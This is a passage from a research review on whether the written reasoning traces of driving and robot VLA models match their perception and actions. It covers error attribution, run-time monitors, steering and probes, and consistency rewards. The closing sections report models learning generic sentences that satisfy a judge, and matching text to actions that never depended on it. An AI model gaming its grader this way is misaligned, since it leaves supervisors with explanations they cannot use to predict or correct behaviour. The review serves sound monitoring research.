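A count of failures leaves out routes that succeeded even though the model gave the wrong name. Wrongly named routes succeeded more often than they failed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Idefics3-8B, and much less often for the other three models. Idefics3 had the largest share of these successes, at 40.4% of all its routes. Hu and colleagues conclude that such successes do not come from reasoning about accessibility.

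A reader of traces would blame perception for the routes where the model named the obstacle wrongly and the path failed. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, these routes make up 63.4% of the total. That share is weak evidence that poor vision caused the failures, because the model also failed on 83% of the routes where it named the obstacle correctly. If it had failed at that rate on the wrongly named routes too, the 63.4% would have dropped only to about 60%.

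When a model names the obstacle correctly but its path fails, Hu and colleagues label the case "pure planning failure" in their table, though they note in the text that a model can name an obstacle and still misjudge where it is. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the most of these cases. Of its failed paths, 97.2% avoided the obstacle but never reached the goal.

Many of the cases in which a model names the obstacle correctly and its path succeeds would occur by chance, so they can't all be credited to good perception. InternVL3.5 named the obstacle correctly on 38.8% of routes and succeeded on 64.1%. If the two were unrelated, both would happen on 24.9% of routes, and both actually happened on 26.5%.

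Naming the obstacle correctly therefore made little difference to success, partly because of how the test was designed. The success rates match those of the drone task, where the model outputs only movements. The names apparently come from separate answers, in which the model writes directions for other users, so a wrong name could not have misled the drone. The drone prompt also gives the obstacle's position and the side on which to pass it, and on 71% of the routes the obstacle is not in the drone's way.

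The results show that a false description and a failed action can easily occur together without one causing the other, but they do not prove that perception is unimportant to navigation.

### When the planner reads only text

Errors are easier to attribute in the camera agent of Hindsbo and colleagues, whose planner gets its visual information as text from a separate VLM. If the VLM reports three cars where there are five, and the planner answers "three", the error came from the VLM. This can be established by comparing the VLM's recorded answer with the scene and the planner's conclusion with that answer, without trusting the planner's account of its own reasoning.

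Hindsbo and colleagues ran 536 simulated tasks with 19 pairings of planner and VLM. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120B, to judge from the full record of each run whether it had succeeded, and to assign each failure one of eight causes. Two of the causes, misreading and miscounting, concern vision. The others include drawing a wrong conclusion from correct answers, stating facts that appeared in no tool output, and asking about the wrong object.

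Average accuracy was 66.2%. It rose to 82.0% when the researchers counted every failure blamed on the VLM as a success. The 15.8-point difference means that 46.7% of all failures were blamed on the VLM.

The 82.0% is still an estimate of what perfect vision would achieve, because no planner ever received the correct answers. It may be too high, because a planner that received them might still have made a later mistake, which the judge's record would not show because it listed only one cause per failure. A wrong count can also change where the camera stops, and therefore every later image. The estimate may also be too low in places, since a wrong visual answer could lead the planner to choose the wrong tool, and the judge might then attribute the failure to that choice.

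Rerunning the tasks with a different VLM gave mixed results. With the largest planner, replacing Moondream2 with the newer Moondream3 raised accuracy on reading text from 55.6% to 83.3% but lowered accuracy on describing objects from 48.3% to 34.8%. The overall average fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.3%. Neither VLM is close to perfect, so these results don't show how much perfect vision would help. A direct test would be to give the planner true answers taken from the simulated scene and let it finish the task.

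### How a kettle became a cabinet door

Even when the written record is complete, what a failure is blamed on can depend on which sentence someone reads. *REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which a language model plans for a robot arm and questions a VLM when an action fails. In one task, the arm had to find a green apple in a kitchen. The apple was in the microwave, and a kettle stood in front of the door.

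In one failed run, the kettle blocked the arm, and the system collected five answers from the VLM about what was wrong. Three named the kettle, one named the cabinet door and one was inconclusive. A language model then summarised the answers, and its summary named the cabinet door as the obstacle. The robot worked on the cabinet and never moved the kettle.

The definition in *ERA* would make this a perception error, because the agent acted on an incorrect description of the current state. Skreta and colleagues instead classify the run as a consistency failure of the language model. One of the five answers was a misperception, but most were right, and the mistake became decisive only when the language model summarised them. A better VLM might have prevented the failure, and a simple majority vote over the answers would have.

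Skreta and colleagues contrast it with a run in which the robot could not put a red cube in a crate because a yellow cube was already there. All the VLM's answers mentioned that the robot was holding the red cube, but none identified the yellow one as the obstacle. The summary repeated this, and they blame the VLM. The cause is still not entirely clear, because a limit on output length cut off many of the VLM's explanations mid-sentence.

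## Checking traces against scenes and actions at run time

Someone supervising a running robot or car has its trace, usually the camera images, and perhaps the planned motion before the agent carries it out. They can check whether the trace's description fits the scene and whether the motion fits the stated manoeuvre. Either check can catch an error in time to intervene, but neither shows whether the trace affected the action. The supervisor can't test that by rewriting the trace and replaying the step, because the agent is already running.

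### How many driving traces hold up

Yu, Feng and Elbaum made both checks by hand in *Drive the Thoughts*. They ran Alpamayo-1.5 in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives, and collected 150 traces, each with the 6.4-second trajectory that followed it. Annotators first judged each trace without seeing the trajectory. They called a trace reliable if the images supported its claims about the scene, the manoeuvre was safe, and the stated reasons justified it.

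One hundred traces passed and 50 failed. Of those that failed, 43 contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent. Some failed in two ways. In one failed trace, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, but the vehicle was in the next lane.

| Stated manoeuvre | Reliable traces |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
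| Holding a set speed | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Searching for a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |

A trace can count in two rows because it can state one decision about speed and another about steering. The manoeuvres with weak results are mostly those that require the model to work out how the lanes connect or whether a gap is free. Explanations held up least often for lane changes and overtaking, where a supervisor would probably want them most.

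The standard is stricter about unsupported claims than about omissions. A trace fails if it describes the vehicle ahead as slower when the images leave this unclear, even if the claim is true. A trace that leaves out a pedestrian can still pass if the manoeuvre is safe. One annotator labelled most of the traces, and a second independently labelled ten and agreed on nine. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety and warn that their rates are not estimates for cars on the road.

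They then checked whether the trajectory carried out the manoeuvre stated in each of the 100 reliable traces. In 26 cases it did not. In the other 74, about half of the original 150, the model described the scene acceptably and then did what it had written.

### Does a mismatch mean danger?

Of the 26 trajectories that departed from a reliable trace, 7 (27%) were unsafe, including one that turned left into the kerb, compared with 2 of the 74 (3%) that matched the trace. Although only nine trajectories were unsafe, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

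The totals also imply that 8 of the 50 trajectories with unreliable traces (16%) were unsafe, so most false descriptions did not come with an unsafe plan. The planner may not have used them, or the mistake may not have mattered for the manoeuvre.

Most mismatches were also harmless, so a car that stopped whenever its plan did not match its text would stop unnecessarily in 19 of the 26 cases, even if it detected mismatches perfectly. Such an alarm is better suited to triggering a less disruptive response, such as asking the model for a new plan, than emergency braking.

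### Why a curve can look like a lane change

An automatic monitor has to compare a sentence with a list of positions. The raw coordinates measure sideways movement from a straight line along the car's initial heading, so a car that stays in its lane on a bend still moves away from that line. On a gentle curve of radius R, a car that has travelled s metres is about s²/2R to the side of the line. At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds, and on a curve of radius 300 m it ends up 64²/600, or 6.8 m, to the side, which is roughly two lane widths, without having changed lanes.

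In one recorded case, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because a trash bin stuck out into its lane. The car did so, moving from 0.96 m right of the lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it. Because the lane bent right, the trajectory still ended 6.58 m to the right of the initial heading, which looks like the opposite of the stated move.

Yu and colleagues' best monitor uses a detailed map. It lists the routes the car could take, picks the one closest to the trajectory, and calculates the car's distance from the lane centre at each point. A language model then receives these distances, the raw coordinates and the trace, and scores how well the trace matches the trajectory.

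| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases and thresholds | 9 | 13 |
| Raw coordinates, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Lane distances added, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 |

Adding lane distances improved the results with all four judges they tried, mainly by removing false alarms on bends.

Bends in the road can distort any test that compares a stated direction with the side a path ends on, including the one by Manalu and colleagues. Such a test can be too lenient as well as too strict, because if the model writes "left" and the car only follows a left-hand bend, the path will seem to match the trace. Bends do not affect the experiment in which Manalu and colleagues edited traces, because it compared two paths through the same scene.

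Lane distances do not help check claims about other vehicles. One judge rejected a trace about keeping distance because the car was accelerating slightly, although the annotators found the plan consistent and safe. The monitor had no measurement of the gap to the vehicle ahead.

Speed is another problem, because Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one. Only Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, came close to that speed, but it raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs.

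With lane distances, each judge flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones. Of 15 further unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, the monitor flagged 7 to 10 with lane distances and 7 to 9 with raw coordinates. All of these tests used traces that a person had already found reliable. If a trace describes a vehicle that isn't there and the model brakes for it, the text and the motion agree, so this kind of monitor can't detect the error.

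### What keyword scoring misses

Labelling traces by hand is slow, so Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, used a program to score 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1, three for each of 100 recorded clips. Their overall fidelity figure of 42.5% is the average of two scores, 35.3% for the objects in the trace and 49.6% for whether the trajectory carried out the stated action. They describe the overall figure as how often the traces match the scene, but only the object score is about the scene.

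For that score, the program searches the text for ten kinds of object and compares them with labels for the clip:

object score = (objects both named and present) / (objects named, relevant to the scene, or both)

Suppose the model correctly writes that it is keeping its distance from the car ahead, while there is also a pedestrian on the pavement and a car in the next lane. The trace scores 1/3, although it contains no mistake. Alpamayo's traces give a driving decision and its causes, so they don't need to list everything nearby. The program also treats a pedestrian as relevant anywhere within 30 m in front of or behind the model's car and 15 m to either side. The 94 "missed pedestrians" that Mayumu and colleagues report may include many whom the model detected but had no reason to mention.

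The same scoring is too lenient about lanes. It counts any vehicle in front as the one being followed if it is within 4 m to either side, a range that reaches into the next lane. It passed 98.1% of the mentions of a vehicle ahead. It could well have passed the trace that Yu and colleagues rejected, which was about a vehicle that was really in the neighbouring lane.

The action score has similar problems. The program counts a stated stop as carried out only if the trajectory ends at less than 0.5 m/s. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², is still moving at 2.2 m/s after 6.4 seconds, so a sensible plan to stop at a distant light would fail this test. This may explain some of the 37.9% of stated stops that the program scored as not carried out. The program judges turns by raw sideways movement, which causes the trouble on bends described above. It is also unclear why 53.3%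 of outputs received a low consistency score when the program found only 78 mismatches. Traces without a recognised action word may have scored low, but this is a guess.

An alarm triggered by changes in the trace, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest, would miss some changes in the trajectory and would also go off without cause. When Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of their area, the trajectory changed but the trace stayed identical in 38 of 265 cases. When they changed only the random seed, the traces differed in 88 of the 100 clips.

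### Choosing the motion that fits the plan

A robot can also choose actions by checking whether their predicted outcomes fulfil its written plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues have a robot model write a plan, such as picking up the soup can, and then generate ten candidate motion sequences for it. A simulator runs each sequence to the point where the model would write its next plan. GPT-4o receives the first image of the episode, the predicted final image and the plan, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

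The method suits a model that plans better than it moves. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct and the failures came from the motion. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, such as putting an unfamiliar pair of objects in a basket, the method succeeded up to 15 percentage points more often than the alternatives. With an unfamiliar camera angle and background, it succeeded only 45% of the time, still more than 17 points above the next best method.

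These results rely on unusually good predictions, because the candidates ran in copies of the simulated environment. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a digital replica, and mistakes in either could make a bad motion look good. Wu and colleagues also note that GPT-4o can misjudge small details of how a gripper meets an object.

If the plan rests on a misperception, the method enforces the mistake. Suppose the arm writes "bowl" when the object is a mug, and some of its ten candidate motions would have correctly gripped the mug by the handle. The checker tests for a bowl gripped by the rim, so it may discard the motions that would have worked. In the earlier calculation, the checker raises d, the probability that the action follows the trace.

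A plan for an object that isn't there might fail with all ten candidates, and that failure could be a useful warning. But Wu and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because, they argue, the plan is often correct or an outside agent can easily correct it. Tests with absent objects by Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that this view is optimistic for unfamiliar scenes.

### Predicting that the reasoning will go wrong

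Karnik, Lee and colleagues try to correct the false plan itself in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. Their method, TRUST, adds a second VLM that receives the same images as the agent and whatever the agent has written so far. It estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct:

V(o, r₁, …, rₜ) = Pr(finished trace is correct | o, r₁, …, rₜ)

Here o is the observation and r₁ to rₜ are the tokens written up to that point. A trace is "correct" if the images support its claims and the behaviour it proposes is appropriate. To train the estimator, Karnik and colleagues sampled six traces for each scene, kept the scenes whose traces contradicted one another, and had a large VLM label each trace. They gave every partial trace the label of the finished one.

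When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the odds of the next token. It takes the ten tokens that the agent considers most likely and reweights each one:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × exp(β × (g(w) − ḡ))

Here g(w) is the predicted log-odds of a correct trace if token w comes next, ḡ is the average of g over the ten tokens, and β sets how strongly the method steers. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 without steering wrote that it would nudge left around a stopped vehicle that did not exist. With steering, it wrote that it would stop for the stop sign ahead.

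Karnik and colleagues compared TRUST with a simpler use of the same estimator, in which the agent writes four complete traces and acts on the one with the highest estimate.

| | No steering | Best of four traces | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 75.9% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| Clips with a collision, all 888 | 16.2% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Clips with a collision, 300 hard ones | 15.3% | 15.3% | 10.7% |

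With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, TRUST corrected 76.1% of the wrong traces and made 5.6% of the correct ones wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged a sample of 100 scenes, the share of correct traces rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, a slightly smaller gain than with Claude Opus 5.

Collisions on the hard clips fell from 46 to 32, which is statistically significant but may be partly due to chance. The hard clips are those in which the unsteered car strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path, and a model whose outputs are partly random will tend to do better on a second attempt at its worst clips. The best-of-four method also got a second attempt and collided just as often as before, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. On the remaining 588 clips, collisions rose slightly, from 98 to 104 as inferred from the percentages, and the reduction over all the clips is not statistically significant.

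With TRUST, each step took about 2.3 seconds on a data-centre processor. A simulator can wait that long, but a moving car cannot.

TRUST also improved the traces of DeepThinkVLA, the robot model from the stove example, but not its success rate. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while success over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

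The unsteered traces also predicted the gripper's movements poorly. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved accordingly during the next ten motions in only 9.0% of cases. They moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some of this stillness is expected, because the model can write that it will grasp an object while the arm is still moving toward it. The opposite movements are harder to explain. After the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

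A second VLM does not remove the risk of misperception either. The one that monitors Alpamayo-1.5 receives the same camera images, so fog or glare could mislead both models. Its training data also included only scenes in which some of the six traces contradicted others, so it had few chances to learn about mistakes the agent makes every time. It can still catch some of these mistakes, as in the stop-sign scene, where all six traces were wrong without steering and right with it.

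### Reading the network instead of the text

A robot's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while processing an input, also provide evidence about what it has perceived. Researchers usually read them with a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to predict a known quantity from them. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained probes on 33 layers of OpenVLA to recover the kinds of facts that a trace also contains, such as whether one object is on another or the gripper has grasped something.

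*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied MolmoBot, a robot model that pairs a VLM with a separate network for motion. Probes of its activations located the target object to within about the width of the gripper. At close range, they estimated its distance with an error of around 1.3 cm. They detected contact with the target with 91.3% accuracy, and still did well above chance when the researchers suddenly moved the object into or out of the gripper. In DeepThinkVLA, 69.3% of the written claims about its grasp were correct. The robots, tasks and labels differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that activations can be a better record of contact than the text.

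A probe's reading can be wrong about the world and still help predict what the robot will do. When the researchers froze MolmoBot's arm on its way to an object, the probe for the stage of the task shifted from reaching towards grasping, and the share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. In the training demonstrations, the arm probably stopped mainly when the gripper was about to act. A written statement that the arm was still reaching would have been correct but less useful for predicting that the gripper would close.

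A probe can show that information is present in the network, but the action may not depend on it. To test this, the researchers edited the part of MolmoBot's activations that represents its wrist angle. The wrist turned in the opposite direction to the edit, by about a third of a degree for each degree edited, as if the robot were correcting for a wrong estimate of its position. Editing the activations is the counterpart of rewriting a trace, and here the action clearly responded to the meaning of the edit.

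Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made a much larger change by inserting activations from one task into the motion network of π0.5 while the robot was looking at the scene for another. The robot reproduced the first task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Inserted activations can evidently override the scene, but a change this large may carry over a whole movement, so the result doesn't show which belief about the scene mattered.

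Activations can also serve as an alarm. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a probe on successful runs of π0.5 to estimate the fraction of the task that remains. Their monitor compares this with a normal schedule:

score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here t is the time elapsed and μ is the average length of a successful run. A high score means the robot seems to be behind schedule. In simulation, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 91% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The calculation takes a fraction of a millisecond, and the monitor needs no examples of failure.

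Part of that success may come from elapsed time, because the score rises with t even if the probe's estimate stays the same, and failed runs may last longer than successful ones. But elapsed time cannot explain everything, because the same method gave only 61% when Bhardwaj and colleagues applied it to the activations of Robometer, a model that rates robot videos. On a real arm, the monitor did well at stacking blocks but worse than chance at pouring coffee beans, where a spill takes up only a small part of the image. It also provides much less information than a trace, since it can't distinguish whether a robot that is behind schedule dropped the cup, misidentified it or moved slowly.

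Researchers train probes on the true answers, an advantage over traces that can make probes look too good. *CueClash* (2026) tested this with questions about depth in still images. On questions with a misleading visual cue, a probe recovered the right answer 71.2% of the time, while the model answered correctly 54.8% of the time. A predictor that never received the model's activations was right 65.2% of the time, so much of the gap between the probe and the model may come from training on the true answers rather than from information the model had but did not write.

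A fairer comparison gives one reader the trace and another the activations from the same run. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) sets up such a comparison for Alpamayo-1.5 and the robot model InstructVLA. In text-only models, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that activations predicted errors better than the text did. Given one trace that would turn out wrong and one that would turn out right, a probe on the activations after the first reasoning step identified the wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that read the text. The models' stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong traces as for right ones (4.55 out of 5, against 4.87). The probe could help a supervisor decide when to distrust a trace, but copying activations from correct traces into wrong ones did not repair the reasoning and reduced accuracy to zero.

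Where researchers look in the network also matters. *What Do They See?* (2026) erased objects from camera images and traced the effects through Alpamayo 1, an earlier model in the same family. The objects influenced the trajectory through several internal routes, some of which were not visible at the point where the VLM passes its results to the trajectory decoder. A probe placed only there could miss a pedestrian who is affecting the steering, even if its readings are otherwise accurate.

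## Training experiments that reward accurate descriptions and matching actions

Run-time checks catch some bad traces after a model writes them. Developers have also tried to make bad traces rarer by changing what they reward during training.

### What ordinary training rewards

Developers usually train a reasoning VLA in two stages. In the first, the model imitates demonstrations that come with written traces. *Alpamayo-R1* defines the objective for this stage as raising log π(trace, action | observation), the log-probability of the recorded text and trajectory. The model learns to predict each word and trajectory value with the correct earlier ones in its context, so it never has to plan after a false sentence of its own. The objective also doesn't compare the trace the model would write with the trajectory it would choose. NVIDIA warns that a model trained only this way may cite causes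 that are not in the scene or plan a path that contradicts its explanation.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates several outputs for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the trajectory, every word that came before a good trajectory also becomes more likely. A model that describes a parked van as moving but still plans the right path learns to repeat the false description. Training discourages the mistake only if the mistake tends to come with worse trajectories.

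Foutter and colleagues looked for this problem in the Alpamayo models. On 200 driving samples, they compared a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from before reinforcement learning with one from after it. An annotator judged whether the explanation had changed and whether it had improved or worsened. The researchers also computed which checkpoint's trajectory was closer to the human driver's.

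Trajectories improved most reliably when the explanation also improved. But they often improved when the explanation stayed the same or got worse, including when both explanations misdescribed the scene. If the text is unchanged, it cannot account for the better trajectory, so training must have changed how the network turns its inputs into motion. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a trajectory reward, because NVIDIA's training recipe rewards reasoning too. Some of the six categories are small, since there are only 200 samples in total.

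### Alpamayo-R1's reward for agreement

*Alpamayo-R1* uses three rewards in training. For the first, a program converts the trajectory into simple motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the behaviour stated in the trace. The output scores 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the program finds no recognisable decision in the text. For the second, a large reasoning model grades the trace from 0 to 5 against a reference trace for the same scene. The third penalises the trajectory for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

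NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45% and agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. A large reasoning model supplied the reward for reasoning quality, and a model of this kind also measured the 45% gain, so part of that gain may reflect what such models tend to score highly.

The agreement reward may also have trained a different output from the one that drives the car. During training, the language model writes the trajectory as 128 discrete tokens, a format NVIDIA says it chose partly for reinforcement learning. On the road, a separate decoder produces the trajectory, so agreement between the text and the tokens is useful only if the decoder produces the same manoeuvre as the tokens.

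It is unclear which of the released models received this training. *Alpamayo-R1* presents reinforcement learning as the last stage of that model's training, but Manalu and colleagues say that Alpamayo-1.5 received it and the Alpamayo-R1 they tested did not. If they are right, experiments on the released Alpamayo-R1 do not test the effect of the agreement reward, and Alpamayo-1.5 is the better test. Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory departed from 26 of 100 reliable traces, so many mismatches remained even if the reward helped.

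### A critic that scores five links

A reward for agreement does not measure whether the scene description is true or whether the justification fits the scene. Foutter and colleagues therefore trained a critic, Pinocchio, to score the five pairs in their consistency test. They built it from a four-billion-parameter VLM and 40,000 driving records. A quarter of the records had traces written by Gemini, and another quarter had outputs from the team's own driving model. In the other half, the team introduced inconsistencies by swapping in a part from another record or having Gemini rewrite one part. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent.

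Four people labelled 100 of the records to check Gemini's labels. The table gives Gemini's agreement with their majority label, excluding ties, and the critic's agreement with Gemini on 250 held-out records. The critic's score is the average of its accuracy on consistent links and its accuracy on inconsistent links.

| Link | Gemini agreed with people | Critic agreed with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 87% | 81% |
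| Description and justification | 87% | 78% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95% | 94% |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 88% | 88% |
| Justification and trajectory | 88% | 90% |

The second link is the least reliable. It was the only one where Gemini agreed with individual annotators less than they agreed with each other (0.39 against 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance). Its name is also misleading, because Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the written description. A trace could therefore pass even if its justification relied on a cyclist that was in the image but missing from its description.

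The critic gives each link a probability of being consistent, and the reward adds up the logarithms:

total reward = −ADE + Σ log P(link is consistent) + format reward

Because of the logarithms, one bad link can outweigh several good ones. Five links at 0.9 add up to −0.5, but if one drops to 0.01, the sum falls to −5.0. The format reward is 1 for a well-formed output and −10 otherwise.

Foutter and colleagues trained copies of one driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, giving each copy a different reward. One copy received only the trajectory reward. For another, a general-purpose VLM graded the output from 0 to 5 against a reference, using the rubric from *Alpamayo-R1*. The researchers tested the copies on about 20,000 scenes from Germany and used Gemini to judge the links.

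| | Before reinforcement learning | Trajectory reward | VLM judge | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |
| All five links consistent | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Image and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
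| Justification and trajectory | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |

The trajectory reward improved the two links that involve the trajectory by 13 to 16 points but improved the description by less than four, and nearly half the descriptions still failed. This is good evidence that ordinary rewards do little to improve grounding, even when they make the stated manoeuvre match the motion more often.

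The critic raised overall consistency by a further 18 points but increased trajectory error by 4%. The ordinary VLM judge did better on the two links that involve the image, which Foutter and colleagues attribute to their critic's lower accuracy on those links. The judge also had the advantage of being able to compare the model's description with a reference description instead of working everything out from the image.

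The critic's 3.9-point lead over the judge may be inflated, because Gemini wrote the reference traces, labelled the critic's training data and graded the final models. Training against a critic that imitates Gemini should raise Gemini's grades even where people would see no improvement. The 18-point gain over the trajectory reward is probably too large to come entirely from this bias, since the judge-based reward also produced a large gain without a critic trained on Gemini's labels.

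#### Hazards added to the road

Foutter and colleagues then tested whether the training helped in unusual situations. They used Gemini to add one hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 scenes. They also used Gemini to judge whether the model's reasoning and trajectory each responded properly, and whether the two were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

| Model | Reasoning responded | Trajectory responded | Both fitted together |
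|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with the VLM judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained with the trajectory reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, but the counts are 5 of 66 scenes against what appears to be 3 of 65, a difference that could easily be chance. The critic-trained model's trajectory responded in about twice as many scenes as Alpamayo-1.5's. That is stronger evidence, but the two models differ in much more than the critic. The critic-trained model's trajectory responded in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for the version trained only on trajectories, which started from the same checkpoint. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that training for consistency makes a model respond better to rare hazards.

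### Rewarding a description of the present and the next state

A simulator records the state of the world, so researchers can reward a description for matching that record without needing a judge to interpret an image. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter VLM this way. The tasks were solving two grid puzzles, finding objects in a 3D environment, controlling a simulated robot arm, and reproducing a picture as code. At each turn, the model described the current state, reasoned about what to do, predicted the next state, and then acted.

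The reward for the text was:

reward = 0.5 × match(description, current state) + 0.5 × match(prediction, next state)

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the true state consists of the positions of the player, boxes and targets. A language model either judges directly whether the agent's description matches the true state, or extracts the positions from the description so that a program can compare them with the true ones. Wang and colleagues had first tried a standard score of similarity between image and text, but it was not sensitive enough to spatial details.

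Requiring the model to write the description and prediction helped even without a reward for their accuracy. The average score over the five tasks was 0.67 for a model trained to reason freely and 0.76 for one trained to write both parts. Adding the accuracy reward raised the average to 0.82, mostly because success in Sokoban rose from 0.61 to 0.79.

The last step also added a new way of assigning credit to individual turns, so the improvement cannot be due to the accuracy reward alone. When Wang and colleagues used the accuracy reward by itself, it improved on the baseline during training, but its benefit was limited while the model received feedback only on the episode as a whole. For example, an agent that describes the boxes correctly at turn three and makes a fatal push at turn nine needs separate feedback on each.

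This reward depends directly on whether the text is true, whereas training with *Estimate-Verify-Update* does not. A higher success rate still does not show that the agent's moves depend on its descriptions, because Chen, Belkhale and colleagues found that training on traces also helped robot arms that wrote nothing when they acted.

### Selecting reasoning that predicts the action

Another approach is to choose better traces before training on them. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues observe that developers usually give every training example the same template. Some parts of a template like that of Zawalski and colleagues may be irrelevant to the action and distract the model.

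Their method selects what to keep in four steps:

1. They write out all the parts for each demonstration and make many versions with random parts missing.
2. They train one model in two roles. In one it writes reasoning and then acts, and in the other it receives the expert's action and writes reasoning that explains it.
3. The second role proposes several traces for each demonstration, and each trace receives a weight.
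4. They pick one trace at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and train a new model on the selected traces.

The weight is:

w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A)

C is the observation and task, A is the expert's action, and Z is the trace. The numerator is large if the model would be likely to write the trace without knowing the action, and if the trace then makes the expert's action likely. The denominator corrects for traces that the model proposes often only because it was given the action.

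On 90 simulated LIBERO tasks, the selected traces were half as long as the full template and gave a slightly higher success rate (79.5%, compared with 78.6% for the full template and 75.9% without reasoning). In driving, the collision rate was 0.30% with the selected traces and 0.38% with full traces. For legged and wheeled robots, the navigation score rose from 19.6 to 39.4, where 100 is a perfect match with the expert.

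The clearest gains came in 468 trials on a real robot arm. Averaged over nine tasks, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials after training on selected traces, 63% after training on full ones and 53% after training without traces. But Ganai and colleagues had suppressed the written reasoning in these trials to make the arm faster. The arm's actions therefore couldn't depend on written reasoning, so the gain shows that the selected traces were useful for training, but not whether they were faithful.

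The selection can also make a trace a better predictor of the action but a poorer record of what the robot perceived. In the simulated arm's data, it favoured short statements of movement and kept the list of visible objects in only about 20% of traces. This makes sense for control, since "move left" predicts a leftward motion better than a list of everything on the table does. But someone checking whether the robot has mistaken a mug for a bowl needs the names of the objects.

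Applying the method only to the object list may be a better compromise. This raised the share of traces that named only task-relevant objects from 0.03% to 25%, and the success rate from 76.1% to 80.3%. Readers of these traces can still see which objects the robot has identified, without searching a long list.

### Does the reward change the action or only the text?

Suppose a driving model writes "slow down" and then speeds up. Training can remove the mismatch by making the model slow down when it writes those words, or by making it write "accelerate" when it is going to accelerate anyway. Both changes earn the same reward for agreement, but only the first makes the action depend on the text. With the second, the text predicts the action better, but the model still chooses the action from the images. A supervisor could use the text to anticipate the car's path, but could not change the path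 by correcting the text.

This is the main objection to rewarding text that a judge finds consistent. Foutter and colleagues concede it, since they had already shown that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A reward for accurate trajectories may even encourage the second change, because it moves the trajectory towards the human driver's path, and adjusting the text may then be the easier way to make text and trajectory agree.

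Wang and colleagues found some evidence for the objection: agents sometimes learned generic sentences that satisfied the judge without describing the particular state. A made-up example is "the box is near the target", which fits many positions of a puzzle. The problem was most evident with the new credit method, which was also better at maximising the reward. They developed ways to reduce the problem, but it shows that a model can learn to satisfy a judge's criteria in this way even when the judge can compare its descriptions with the true state.

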